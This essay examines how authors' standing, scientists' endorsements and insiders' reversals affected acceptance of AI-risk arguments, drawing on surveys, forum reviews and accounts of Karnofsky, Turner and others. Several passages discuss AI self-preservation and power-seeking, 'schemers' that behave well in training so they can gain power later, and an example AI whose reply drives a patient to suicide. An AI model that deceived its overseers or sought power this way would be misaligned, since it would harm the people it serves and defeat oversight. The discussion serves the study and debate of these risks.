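An author admired in one community can be unknown in another. Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, gave eight short introductions to AI safety to researchers picked at random from those who had published at three leading machine learning conferences. About 28 people read or watched all eight and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

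| Overall rank | Author and piece | Place in the reading order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jacob Steinhardt, "More Is Different for AI" | 3 |
| 2 | Vael Gates, talk on what AI researchers think | 7 |
| 3 | Sam Bowman, on why language researchers should engage with safety | 1 or 2 |
| 4 | John Schulman, on common arguments about alignment | 8 |
| 5 | Stuart Russell, "Of Myths and Moonshine" | 1 or 2 |
| 6 | Paul Christiano, talk on current alignment work | 6 |
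| 7 | Ajeya Cotra, on why alignment could be hard | 5 |
| 8 | Joe Carlsmith, talk on power-seeking AI | 4 |

Effective altruists admired the three lowest-ranked pieces, as did Gates and Burns. Steinhardt and Bowman were professors who published machine learning research, while Carlsmith was a philosopher and Cotra worked for a funder. Several participants said they wanted to hear from AI researchers, which suggests that they cared who was speaking.

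The participants could see the authors' names, but the ranking doesn't closely follow fame in machine learning. Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, came fifth. Gates, who was not an AI researcher, came second with a talk about interviews with roughly a hundred people much like the audience. Gates was running the survey and had not yet paid the participants, which could have made them generous, though Gates thought they seemed happy to criticise.

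The pieces also made different claims. Steinhardt mostly argued that AI systems can change in kind as they grow, and hardly discussed human extinction. Carlsmith argued directly that AI might permanently take power from people. Participants complained about speculation, philosophy and an emphasis on fear, so they may have been reacting to Carlsmith's conclusion more than to his lack of standing. One reader of the results suspected that status affects even these complaints, because people call an idea deep when it comes from someone they respect and speculative when it comes from a stranger.

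Participants were also all told to read the pieces in the same order. The three lowest-ranked pieces came consecutively in the middle, starting with Carlsmith's. If his talk annoyed people, they may have judged Cotra and Christiano more harshly. Tiredness is a less likely explanation, since the last two pieces ranked second and fourth. Shuffling the order for each participant would have removed this problem.

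The top places are also uncertain. Steinhardt averaged 5.7 for how much people liked the piece and Gates 5.4, a difference that chance could easily produce. The survey had no question about whether anybody had changed their mind, and how much researchers liked a piece may not match how much it influenced them. For example, a researcher might dislike Carlsmith's talk and still worry about it for months.

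LessWrong users had rather different preferences. In their review of 2022, "More Is Different for AI" came 105th, while another essay by Cotra, with a similar message to the one in the survey, came tenth. Established users, with at least 1,000 karma, cast 56% of the votes in that review. Voters were also choosing the year's most valuable posts, and people who already know a subject learn little from an introduction to it.

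The two rankings suggest that an alignment writer's standing depends on the audience, but the essays also differed in subject, style and purpose. One commenter proposed a follow-up with the names on the essays swapped. Gates agreed that status seemed important but doubted they would have the time, money or access to participants to test it.

### The essays nobody remembers

All the texts discussed so far eventually found readers. Historians of the field know about Wei Dai's 2003 message because the idea later became important and somebody looked for its origins. If an unknown writer had an equally good idea that nobody repeated, historians would have no later version to compare it with.

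LessWrong published 5,330 posts in 2022, and 4,751 of them received no nomination in the review. Most were probably not worth remembering, but it is still necessary to look at them, as some made-up figures show.

| | Well-known authors | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Essays posted | 200 | 2,000 |
| Essays with a good argument | 60 | 100 |
| Good essays that become influential | 36 | 30 |

Suppose only good essays become influential, and a good essay has a 60% chance of success if its author is well known and a 30% chance if its author is a newcomer. In this example, the successes are 36 essays by well-known authors and 30 by newcomers, so someone who saw only those essays might think names hardly mattered. Comparing success rates across all essays would exaggerate the effect of names. The rates are 18% for well-known authors and 1.5% for newcomers, a twelvefold difference that arises mostly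 because a smaller share of the newcomers' essays are good.

Forum staff have tried to find neglected posts. The count of links between LessWrong posts was partly meant to find "hidden gems", but a post that nobody read has no links. The EA Forum asked users to mark the most valuable posts of 2022 and then adjusted the totals for karma. In *Posts from 2022 you thought were valuable or underrated*, the organisers admitted that few people had taken part and that they had shown users the posts in order of karma, so good posts with low scores were near the bottom of the list.

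A better sample would be drawn at random from every post in a given period, regardless of score, including first posts that moderators rejected. The researchers would record each author's standing on the day of posting, because Janus posted "Simulators" in 2022 without the reputation it later brought. They would sample newcomers more heavily, since good essays are rarer among them. At the rates in the table, finding 40 good essays in each group would take about 800 essays by newcomers and 130 by well-known authors. Forty in each group would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 60% and 30%.

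Several qualified readers would then judge each essay without seeing its author's name, score or comments. They would also say whether they recognised the text or guessed the writer. Some readers should come from outside the forum, because regular users may share its tastes. The researchers could then compare how often people had read, linked to and cited essays of similar quality by authors of different standing.

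Hindsight would still bias judgments of old essays, because a reader in 2026 already knows which ideas caught on. An argument for "inner alignment" now looks familiar and sensible partly because so many people have repeated it. It would be better to have readers rate new posts in the week they appear, keep the ratings secret, and check two years later which posts had found an audience.

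## What did endorsements by well-known scientists change?

Most people who have heard that AI might cause human extinction have never read a LessWrong post. They are more likely to have heard that Stephen Hawking or Geoffrey Hinton was worried about it. An endorsement is a public statement of support for a thesis or text by someone whose reputation comes from other work. It can bring an idea to people its author could not have reached.

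An endorsement can lead more people to examine an argument, or it can persuade people directly because they trust the endorser. If a poll finds more people worried after a famous scientist speaks, the result doesn't show which of these happened. If the endorser gives only the conclusion and not the reasoning of the older essays, listeners have nothing to check and can only trust the conclusion or ignore it.

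### Hawking, Russell and *Superintelligence*

Hawking's first well-known warning about AI came in May 2014, two months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared. Hawking, Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote in the *Independent* that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. They complained that hardly anyone was studying the risks outside a few small institutes, including Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's. The book can't have prompted the article, but the four clearly knew that Bostrom and Yudkowsky had been making the argument.

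That December, Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. He said it would redesign itself faster and faster, while slow biological evolution held humans back. This argument resembles Yudkowsky's side of the FOOM debate, and it explains how machines might overtake people but not why they would harm them. Hawking gave a reason in October 2015, when he answered readers' questions on Reddit. He said the danger was competence rather than malice, and credited Omohundro with the point that a very intelligent AI would probably try to survive and gather resources whatever its goal was. Readers of that answer got the argument of "The Basic AI Drives" along with Hawking's name, while the BBC's headline gave only his name and the conclusion.

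Russell gave the fullest explanation, in the short essay "Of Myths and Moonshine" (November 2014). He argued that any capable optimiser tends to push the things its designers left out of its objective to extremes. For example, a machine that runs a factory solely to cut costs will pollute a nearby river without limit if this saves even a little money. Russell compared the result to King Midas getting exactly what he asked for. He added that such a machine would try to stay in existence and acquire resources. The reasoning matches Omohundro's and Bostrom's, but Russell put it in the language of optimisation, which AI researchers use every day.

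The clearest measurable result of the 2014 episode was funding. Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014, and in January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded. That July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 research projects. Nobody can say how much of this funding was due to the book, the scientists or Musk's existing interests.

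There is much less evidence that AI researchers changed their minds. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence, as Bostrom defined it. Of the 80 who replied, 92.5% said it was more than 25 years away or would never come. Etzioni concluded that experts did not see it as a threat. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. They were right about that, since someone who expects a danger in 40 years can still want work on it to start now.

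### Hinton, Bengio and the one-sentence statement

In May 2023 Hinton, who had just left Google, said he now thought digital intelligence might be better than the biological kind. Many copies of the same neural network can learn from different data and then share everything they have learned, which people can't do. He added that an AI able to set its own subgoals would soon notice that gaining more control helps with almost any task.

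Hinton's second point is instrumental convergence again. Bostrom had also made the first point, listing copying and shared memory among the advantages of digital minds, but Hinton reached it through his own work on computer hardware. His support is more informative than if he had only repeated Bostrom's book, because he is less likely to share Bostrom's mistakes.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, published "How Rogue AIs may Arise" the same month. Early alignment essays had mostly been about accidents, such as machines adopting dangerous subgoals. Bengio described these too, but gave as much weight to people who might deliberately build or instruct a destructive AI.

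The statement that Hinton and Bengio signed at the end of that month included neither explanation. In its single sentence, quoted by Kestin and Soares (2026) in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the signatories called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

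The journalist AJ Dellinger later called the statement agreeable and "ultimately meaningless". It contains no argument, but the list of names showed that cranks were not the only people worried about extinction. People in machine learning who had dismissed LessWrong articles because they had never heard of the author could not dismiss Hinton for that reason.

In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 US voters, 70% agreed with the Statement on AI Risk, which says that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024 agreed with the same wording. Without a poll from before the statement, we can't tell how many people it persuaded. It is also easy to agree that something should be a priority when nobody has to say what it should replace.

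Government funding is also hard to attribute to these endorsements. Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, before Hinton spoke out or the statement was published. ChatGPT had been available for five months by then, and ministers could see that AI was improving.

### Researchers' opinions before and after 2023

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, using similar questions each time. Its 2022 survey ran a few months before ChatGPT was released. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the next survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in autumn 2023, after the warnings and the extinction statement.

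| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of an outcome as bad as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 69% | 70% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers' median estimate of the risk did not change, although two of the most respected people in their field had announced that they were frightened. Over the same period, in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, their forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years closer, after moving only one year in the previous six. Support for safety research grew almost entirely before 2022. The endorsements of 2014 may have contributed, as may six years of better AI and published safety research.

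The 2022 and 2023 risk figures come from slightly different questions. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes the 2022 figure, which is for "extremely bad" long-run effects such as extinction, while the 2023 figure is for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

A median can also stay the same when many estimates change. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 40%. The median is 5% and the average is 9.3%. If the four most worried researchers double their estimates, the average rises to 17.3% but the median is still 5%. However, there is no sign that a large group became much more worried. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction was 48% in 2022 and between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the question.

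These surveys don't show what would have happened without Hinton's and Bengio's endorsements. Perhaps the endorsements made some researchers more worried, while others became less worried after using chatbots that seemed polite and harmless. Still, the results make it unlikely that the endorsements greatly changed the typical researcher's estimate of the risk within a few months.

### Agreeing without knowing the argument

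Researchers could share the endorsers' concern without having learned the reasoning behind it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning. While 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. The survey came a decade after Bostrom's book, and after Hawking, Russell and Hinton had all used the idea in public.

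About half of Field's respondents (51%) agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what Omohundro claimed. More respondents accepted this idea than knew the specialist term for it, but fewer accepted it than shared the general concern. Some people's concern was also shallow, since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated.

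Respondents who were more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. The reverse is also plausible, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. The sample was also skewed, since only about a tenth of those invited replied and some of those who did were safety researchers.

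Field also ran a small experiment that tested persuasion more directly. Each participant read one of four texts, assigned at random: Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or a *Wired* article that did not mention existential risk. Participants rated the same nine beliefs before and after reading. They found Russell's text the most convincing, but none of the texts significantly changed what they believed.

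Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, so Field could have missed a moderate effect. Still, readers' approval of an eminent scientist's argument was a poor predictor of whether it changed their minds. The researchers in Gates and Burns's reading study had liked the same essay less, ranking it fifth of eight.

Longer conversations may influence researchers more than endorsements do. In February and March 2022, before the famous endorsements of 2023, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off. The researchers were fairly evenly split on both. When Gates contacted them again five to six months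 later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work.

Gates was neither famous nor an AI researcher, so reputation probably doesn't explain this. The interviews also let people raise their own objections and hear an answer. But the 51% figure is self-reported, and there was no comparison group who had talked to Gates about something else. A lasting effect also needn't mean more worry, since someone might have thought about the argument for months and become surer that it was wrong.

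### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that companies train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, that such systems will end up with goals nobody chose, and that a superhuman one would pursue its goals at humanity's expense. These arguments restate the ideas of inner alignment and instrumental convergence in plainer words.

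The endorsers recommended the book for different reasons and to different degrees:

- Jon Wolfsthal, a nuclear policy expert, found it a compelling case that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity.
- Ben Bernanke, a Nobel laureate in economics, called it a compelling account of the risks AI could pose, which is a weaker claim.
- George Church, a Harvard geneticist, drew attention to the book's stories about inventors who failed to foresee disasters, such as the one who gave the world both leaded petrol and Freon.
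- Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, doubted that AI's current path would lead to extinction. He admitted this might be a failure of imagination and thought the authors' proposals deserved serious consideration.

Shanahan explicitly did not accept the claim in the book's title, though a shopper who saw the four endorsers' names on the cover might suppose that they all did. He recommended reading the book and taking precautions. This may have made him a useful endorser, because sceptical readers could follow his advice without first changing their minds.

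The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, so it got attention. A public event at Harvard in March 2026 provides some evidence about persuasion. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on the book, then answered questions and counterarguments for about 50 minutes. Before and after the event, Kestin and Soares asked the audience for the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They matched the before and after answers of 89 people.

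| How much people had heard of the arguments before | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing at all. The whole audience averaged 50.5% before the event and 56.9% after it, both far above the 2023 average of 16.2% among AI researchers. People who attend a weekday evening event about human extinction are not typical. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, and some of the audience may have given the answer they thought was expected.

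The differences between the rows are more informative than the overall rise. People who knew the arguments well had less to learn, which would explain why their views changed less. Few newcomers can have had a strong opinion of Soares beforehand, so his name probably mattered less than it would on LessWrong, though a lecture at Harvard gives any speaker some authority. Newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose the most, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, which is a large increase after an hour spent mostly on one side of a dispute. The two experts who became less worried are too few to show a trend.

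### What promotion does for a paper

These episodes had no control group, because nobody could release the same book with and without the endorsements. Researchers have made closer comparisons for ordinary scientific papers.

Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, studied two Twitter accounts with large audiences that regularly share new machine learning papers. They compared more than 7,000 shared papers with others from the same year and venue, on similar topics and by similarly prominent authors. The median citation count was 24 for papers shared by one account and 14 for the matched papers. For the other account, the medians were 31 and 12.

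Weissburg and colleagues had review scores for 939 pairs and found no clear difference, which is some evidence that the accounts weren't simply picking better papers. But review scores are a rough measure of quality, and the people behind the accounts may be good at spotting papers that researchers will want to use. The two accounts often chose the same papers, which suggests that they either copied each other or both responded to something the scores didn't measure.

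In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion*, Branch, Côté and colleagues (2024) chose papers at random to rule out this kind of selection. Eleven life scientists, most with more than 10,000 followers, each promoted ten papers from a journal in their field on Twitter. For each of these papers, the team also tracked four from the same journal and month that they had not promoted.

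On the day of the tweet, people downloaded the promoted papers 3.9 times as often as the others. Three years later, about twice as many tweets had been written about the promoted papers. Their citations were 7% higher on one database and 12% higher on another, but these differences were small enough to be chance. A tweet typically had about 3,000 views and 18 clicks through to the paper.

Two smaller trials also found no gain in citations. In *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles*, which covers 162 papers, promotion raised a score based on news and social media mentions but not the number of people who saved the papers to read. In *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing*, which covers 177 papers, promotion made no detectable difference to visits or downloads either.

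So selection may explain at least part of the gap that Weissburg and colleagues found, though part of it may be a real effect. Machine learning researchers use Twitter heavily and publish far more papers than anyone can read, so trusted accounts may determine which papers they notice. A single tweet about fish is also a poor proxy for a front-page newspaper story about Hinton. The trials are most useful as a warning that a burst of attention, which is easy to measure, may have little effect on what researchers go on to use.

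### Signing the same statement for different reasons

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic went public, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could concentrate power and escape human control. They also accuse it of weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, counted more than 1,000 signers within a week.

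Soares and the psychologist Steven Pinker both signed it. Less than two months earlier, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) had called most AI doom scenarios "preposterous", beginning with the paperclip maximiser. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for developing AI as fast as possible, also signed. According to Dellinger (2026), in *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, Verdon objects to Anthropic's growing power and fears it will use regulation to hold back competitors. Émile Torres, a prominent critic of Verdon's movement, signed too.

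*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, as saying that the signers "disagree on almost everything". They could all sign the accusation against Anthropic because it has several parts, which allow it to appeal both to people who fear that AI will escape control and to people who think that fear is absurd but distrust a powerful company. The range of signers is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic is not confined to one faction, but the number of signatures is little evidence of how many people accept any particular argument about alignment.

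Some people who agreed with the statement did not sign it. Hendrycks reported that several safety groups told him privately they agreed but could not risk their relationships or future funding. Nathan Lambert, who advocates openly released models, believes that Anthropic is seeking power but found the wording too strong.

A list of signers also leaves out the people who declined. Suppose an organiser asks 200 well-known scientists to support a thesis, and 30% will sign if the case for it is strong but only 10% if it is weak. A strong case would produce about 60 signatures and a weak one about 20. If the organiser publishes 25 names, the list is evidence that the case is weak, but readers can't work this out unless they know how many people the organiser asked. For this reason, a survey of a broad sample of researchers, despite its faults, is a better guide to expert opinion than an open letter.

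### Endorsers who had read the arguments

Endorsements by well-known scientists can reflect the quality of an argument rather than substitute reputation for it. Eminent people have something to lose by supporting a bad thesis, and several of these endorsers clearly knew the reasoning. The third edition of Russell's textbook, written with Peter Norvig and published several years before *Superintelligence*, already discussed Yudkowsky's work on friendly AI and Omohundro's dangerous chess program. Hawking cited Omohundro. If people like this support only arguments that survive their scrutiny, their support depends partly on the quality of the argument, and the public is right to take some notice of it.

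How much notice a reader should take of an endorsement depends on how many endorsers read the argument. In the earlier worked example, an endorsement from a researcher who had judged the argument raised a reader's probability from 0.5 to 0.65. Suppose only half of all endorsers judge the argument as that researcher did, and the other half sign 55% of the time regardless of its quality, because a friend asked them or because they like the conclusion. An endorsement from someone whose habits the reader doesn't know then raises the probability only to 0.58. The reader has good reason to place an endorser in the first half if that person explains the argument in their own words, as Russell did, but not if they only sign a one-sentence statement.

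An endorser who has read the main essays on AI risk may still be responding to something else. Those essays had been available for years before Hinton and Bengio publicly warned about the danger, and both said that the abilities of recent language models had changed their view of how soon it might come. Bostrom's fame and the quality of his arguments had not increased in the two years before May 2023, so neither can explain why the two scientists spoke out when they did.

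## What did insiders' changes of mind and resignations change?

People noticed Hinton's and Bengio's warnings in 2023 partly because both had spent their careers building the technology they now feared. A warning from someone with good reason to keep quiet can be stronger evidence than the same warning from a lifelong campaigner, even if the campaigner knows more.

Suppose a reader gives a claim about AI risk a probability of 50%. An advocate who has argued for the claim for years would affirm it again with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.80 if it is false, so hearing the advocate affirm it raises the reader's probability to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. A sceptic would come to accept the claim with probability 0.40 if it is true and 0.10 if it is false, so hearing the sceptic affirm it raises the reader's probability to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10), or 80%. The sceptic's change of mind, however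 surprising, would not affect the reader's estimate if it were equally likely whether the claim was true or false.

The figure of 80% applies only if the reader chose this sceptic in advance. Newspapers report striking conversions, but not the sceptics who read the same book and keep their view. Suppose 20 such sceptics examine the claim separately. At least one will almost certainly convert if the claim is true, but the chance of this is still 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, if it is false. A reader who hears only that some sceptic has changed their mind should therefore raise their probability that the claim is true from 50% to 53%.

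### Karnofsky's objections in 2012

Holden Karnofsky said in advance what would change his mind about AI risk, and later explained why he had changed it. In 2007 he co-founded GiveWell, which recommends charities, and met people who introduced him to Yudkowsky's ideas. He never dismissed them completely. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he called the risks and benefits of AI enormous and thought it a shame that many people laughed at the subject. But he didn't think donors would do much good by supporting the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called.

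One of Karnofsky's three main objections in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) was to the Institute's hope of designing an extremely powerful AI with provably safe goals. He imagined that the Institute had produced such a design and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof. He still put the chance of disaster above 90% if the Institute switched the machine on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them along the way.

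Karnofsky's best-known objection concerned "tool AI". A tool works out the best action and explains it to the user, whereas an agent carries it out itself. Google Maps, for example, compares routes and shows the user the best one, but it doesn't try to make anyone take it. He thought people could build even very advanced AI as a tool, then use it to study how to make agents safe. He complained that the Institute had published practically nothing on this possibility.

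He also thought the Institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump to human-level AI. He saw a more than 90% chance that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant.

Karnofsky also objected that he had seen no impressive endorsements of the Institute's arguments. The investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil supported the Institute, but Karnofsky had found no public statement in which either agreed with its specific views. He promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply, and said that better endorsements or achievements might also change his mind.

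Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's director, accepted that the complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had not clearly answered in writing. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, thanked Karnofsky for the criticism but argued that a tool would need much of the same safety work as an agent, because somebody has to define a good answer and can get the definition wrong. In an example he took from a commenter, a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI predicts that the patient will commit suicide on reading that death is certain and close, so it gives that reply. The suicide gets rid of the disease at no cost, even though the AI has only displayed text.

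Yudkowsky also pointed out that most software acts without human approval. A car's stability control intervenes without the driver's permission, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. A systems administrator commented on Karnofsky's post that they would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible. AI companies have since done much the same with chatbots, which now write and run code for hours on their own.

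### What changed Karnofsky's mind

In 2016, Karnofsky explained his reversal in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, and did not list Yudkowsky's reply among his reasons. He had felt unqualified to judge the Institute's ideas, and had treated its lack of endorsements from relevant experts as the most important fact about the Institute. He had assumed that any important topic had a community of experts, and that they were ignoring the Institute because they had strong counterarguments. His best guess was that these had something to do with tool AI.

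He began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting people who worked in machine learning. Their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the Institute's topics or afraid of seeming unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk.

The biggest change came with *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before its release and thought its message very similar to the Institute's, though clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. But public figures praised it, and Russell agreed that aligning AI's values with people's was a problem. The criticisms Karnofsky saw did not convince him, and no AI researcher he came across used his argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 persuaded him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

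Karnofsky had known the core argument for years, and changed his mind when he saw how other people reacted to it. This was reasonable, given what he had believed about their silence. Suppose experts who have examined a claim stay silent 20% of the time if it is true and 95% of the time if it is false, while experts who have not examined it always stay silent. Someone who gives the claim a 50% chance of being true, and is 90% sure that the experts have examined it, should drop to 23% on finding them silent. If that person then learns that there was only a 10% chance the experts had examined it, their estimate should rise to 48%, about double, although nobody has offered a new argument for the claim.

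Arguments about the technology influenced Karnofsky less. He had learned more about deep learning and about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. Reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and both methods made it hard to see how a system reached its answers. These points count directly against his 2012 objection, whoever makes them. He also said he had come to think better of effective altruists, which made him more willing to believe they had thought their arguments through.

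An outsider should give Karnofsky's reversal less weight than the sceptic's in the example. Karnofsky had said in 2012 that endorsements might change his mind, so anyone who knew of Russell's endorsement could have predicted some of the change. A reader who treated Russell's and Karnofsky's views as independent evidence would partly be counting Russell's twice.

Karnofsky concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the question than Bostrom or MIRI's staff. He resolved to treat a lack of endorsements as weaker evidence against an argument.

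### The funding that followed

Karnofsky's change of mind affected the field so much because he ran Open Philanthropy, which grew out of GiveWell and had a lot of money to give away. Open Philanthropy helped fund the Future of Life Institute's 2015 research grants, and in 2016 Karnofsky argued that AI risk was an outstanding cause for donors.

MIRI benefited less than one might expect. Before deciding on a grant in 2016, Open Philanthropy asked four technical advisers and eight outside reviewers to assess some of MIRI's best recent work. The advisers included Christiano and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. They thought the total output was about what an intelligent graduate student might produce unsupervised in one to three years. Open Philanthropy decided against $1.5 million a year but gave $500,000, partly in recognition of MIRI's early work describing the alignment problem.

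A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It said it had increased its support in large part because one machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation in the field had written a very positive review of a MIRI result called logical induction. Taken together, its advisers' views still left it sceptical of MIRI's research. The reviewer's reputation clearly mattered, but the reviewer had also examined the work, which Open Philanthropy had found hard to judge for itself.

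Open Philanthropy added $2.65 million in 2019 and, according to its grant page *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General support (2020)*, $7.7 million in 2020. The four grants total about $14.6 million. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026, according to *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*.

Karnofsky left in April 2024. AI's progress would have attracted some of this money without him. His reversal probably helped the general claim that AI could acquire dangerous goals more than it helped MIRI's particular theories about how to prevent that. Researchers who thought little of those theories could now get paid to work on the problem.

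### Turner's doubts about his own theorems

Alex Turner, who wanted LessWrong to show comments before their authors' names, moved in the other direction. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gave the first formal theory of when the best strategies for most goals involve gaining power. Suppose a machine can choose between a door that switches it off and a door that leads to a choice of three other outcomes. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one its goal ranks highest, the second door is better for three-quarters of possible goals.

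The theorems are about perfect strategies for goals drawn from a wide range. They don't establish which goal training will give a real system, or how well the system will pursue it. Turner and his coauthors warned in the paper's conclusion that trained systems are rarely optimal and that the results did not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Turner later said he sometimes fantasised about retracting the paper because it might mislead people about this.

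Turner went further in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), writing that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving such theorems. He blamed the idea that reinforcement learning produces systems that want reward, and quoted a passage from *Superintelligence* that makes this assumption. He argued that in modern training, reward controls how strongly each update changes the network and needn't become something the network tries to get.

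Turner had also been reading a draft of "Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom" (2024), by the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. The paper responds to an argument that Joe Carlsmith had set out about "schemers", AIs that behave well in training so that they can gain power later. According to this argument, an AI that behaves well for innocent reasons needs fairly specific goals, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal. There are therefore more possible schemers, so, other things being equal, training should probably produce one.

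Belrose and Pope used the same reasoning to reach a conclusion known to be false. Suppose a network is trained to add four-digit numbers on 992 examples. Nearly all the functions that fit those examples give wrong answers for the rest of the 100 million possible pairs. If we went by the count, we would expect the network to fail on new sums, but real networks learn to add. So we can't predict which function training will find just by counting the possibilities.

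The two had made a broader case in "AI Is Easy to Control" (2023), arguing that developers can inspect and change every connection in an artificial network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Pope had also objected to comparing AI training with evolution, because evolution selected genes that shape how a brain learns, whereas training adjusts the network itself.

Most replies addressed the arguments. Hubinger agreed that counting functions was invalid, but said that his own version counted the network's possible parameter settings, many of which can produce the same behaviour. Turner doubted that anyone understood those settings well enough to count them. One commenter called Turner's memo "deeply confused", arguing that Bostrom had been describing systems that keep learning while they act and plan for long-term results, and that AI companies were already moving beyond the simpler training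 that Turner discussed.

The exchange also narrowed the disagreement. Turner claimed that a model trained mainly to predict text, with a little human feedback, was very unlikely to become a schemer. One commenter agreed that it probably wouldn't, but put the chance nearer 5% than 0.1%. Another asked about systems that spend a very long time learning to achieve real outcomes, and Turner replied that such training could be a very bad idea. A few people complained about mockery or about the failings of rationalists in general, but hardly anyone discussed whether Turner's past work gave him special authority.

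A reader who understands the power-seeking theorems can see their limits without knowing who proved them. For example, the philosopher David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* (2024) raises five challenges to using the theorems as evidence of catastrophe. Turner's doubts are more useful to people who can't follow the mathematics, who learn that someone who stood to gain from the theorems' importance thinks others may overrate them. Turner still worried about people deliberately building autonomous agents, misuse by governments, and the concentration of power, so his doubts don't mean he thinks AI is safe.

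Turner's change of mind was discussed mostly on forums, while resignations over the dangers of AI have made national news. Someone who follows only the news will therefore hear about more people becoming more afraid of AI than less afraid, whichever is actually more common.

### Kokotajlo and *AI 2027*

Someone who leaves an AI company in protest may reveal new information or make a new argument. They may also give up something valuable, which is evidence that they are sincere. New information, new arguments and evidence of sincerity have different effects on what an outsider should believe.

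Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time it built human-level AI. OpenAI wanted departing employees to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

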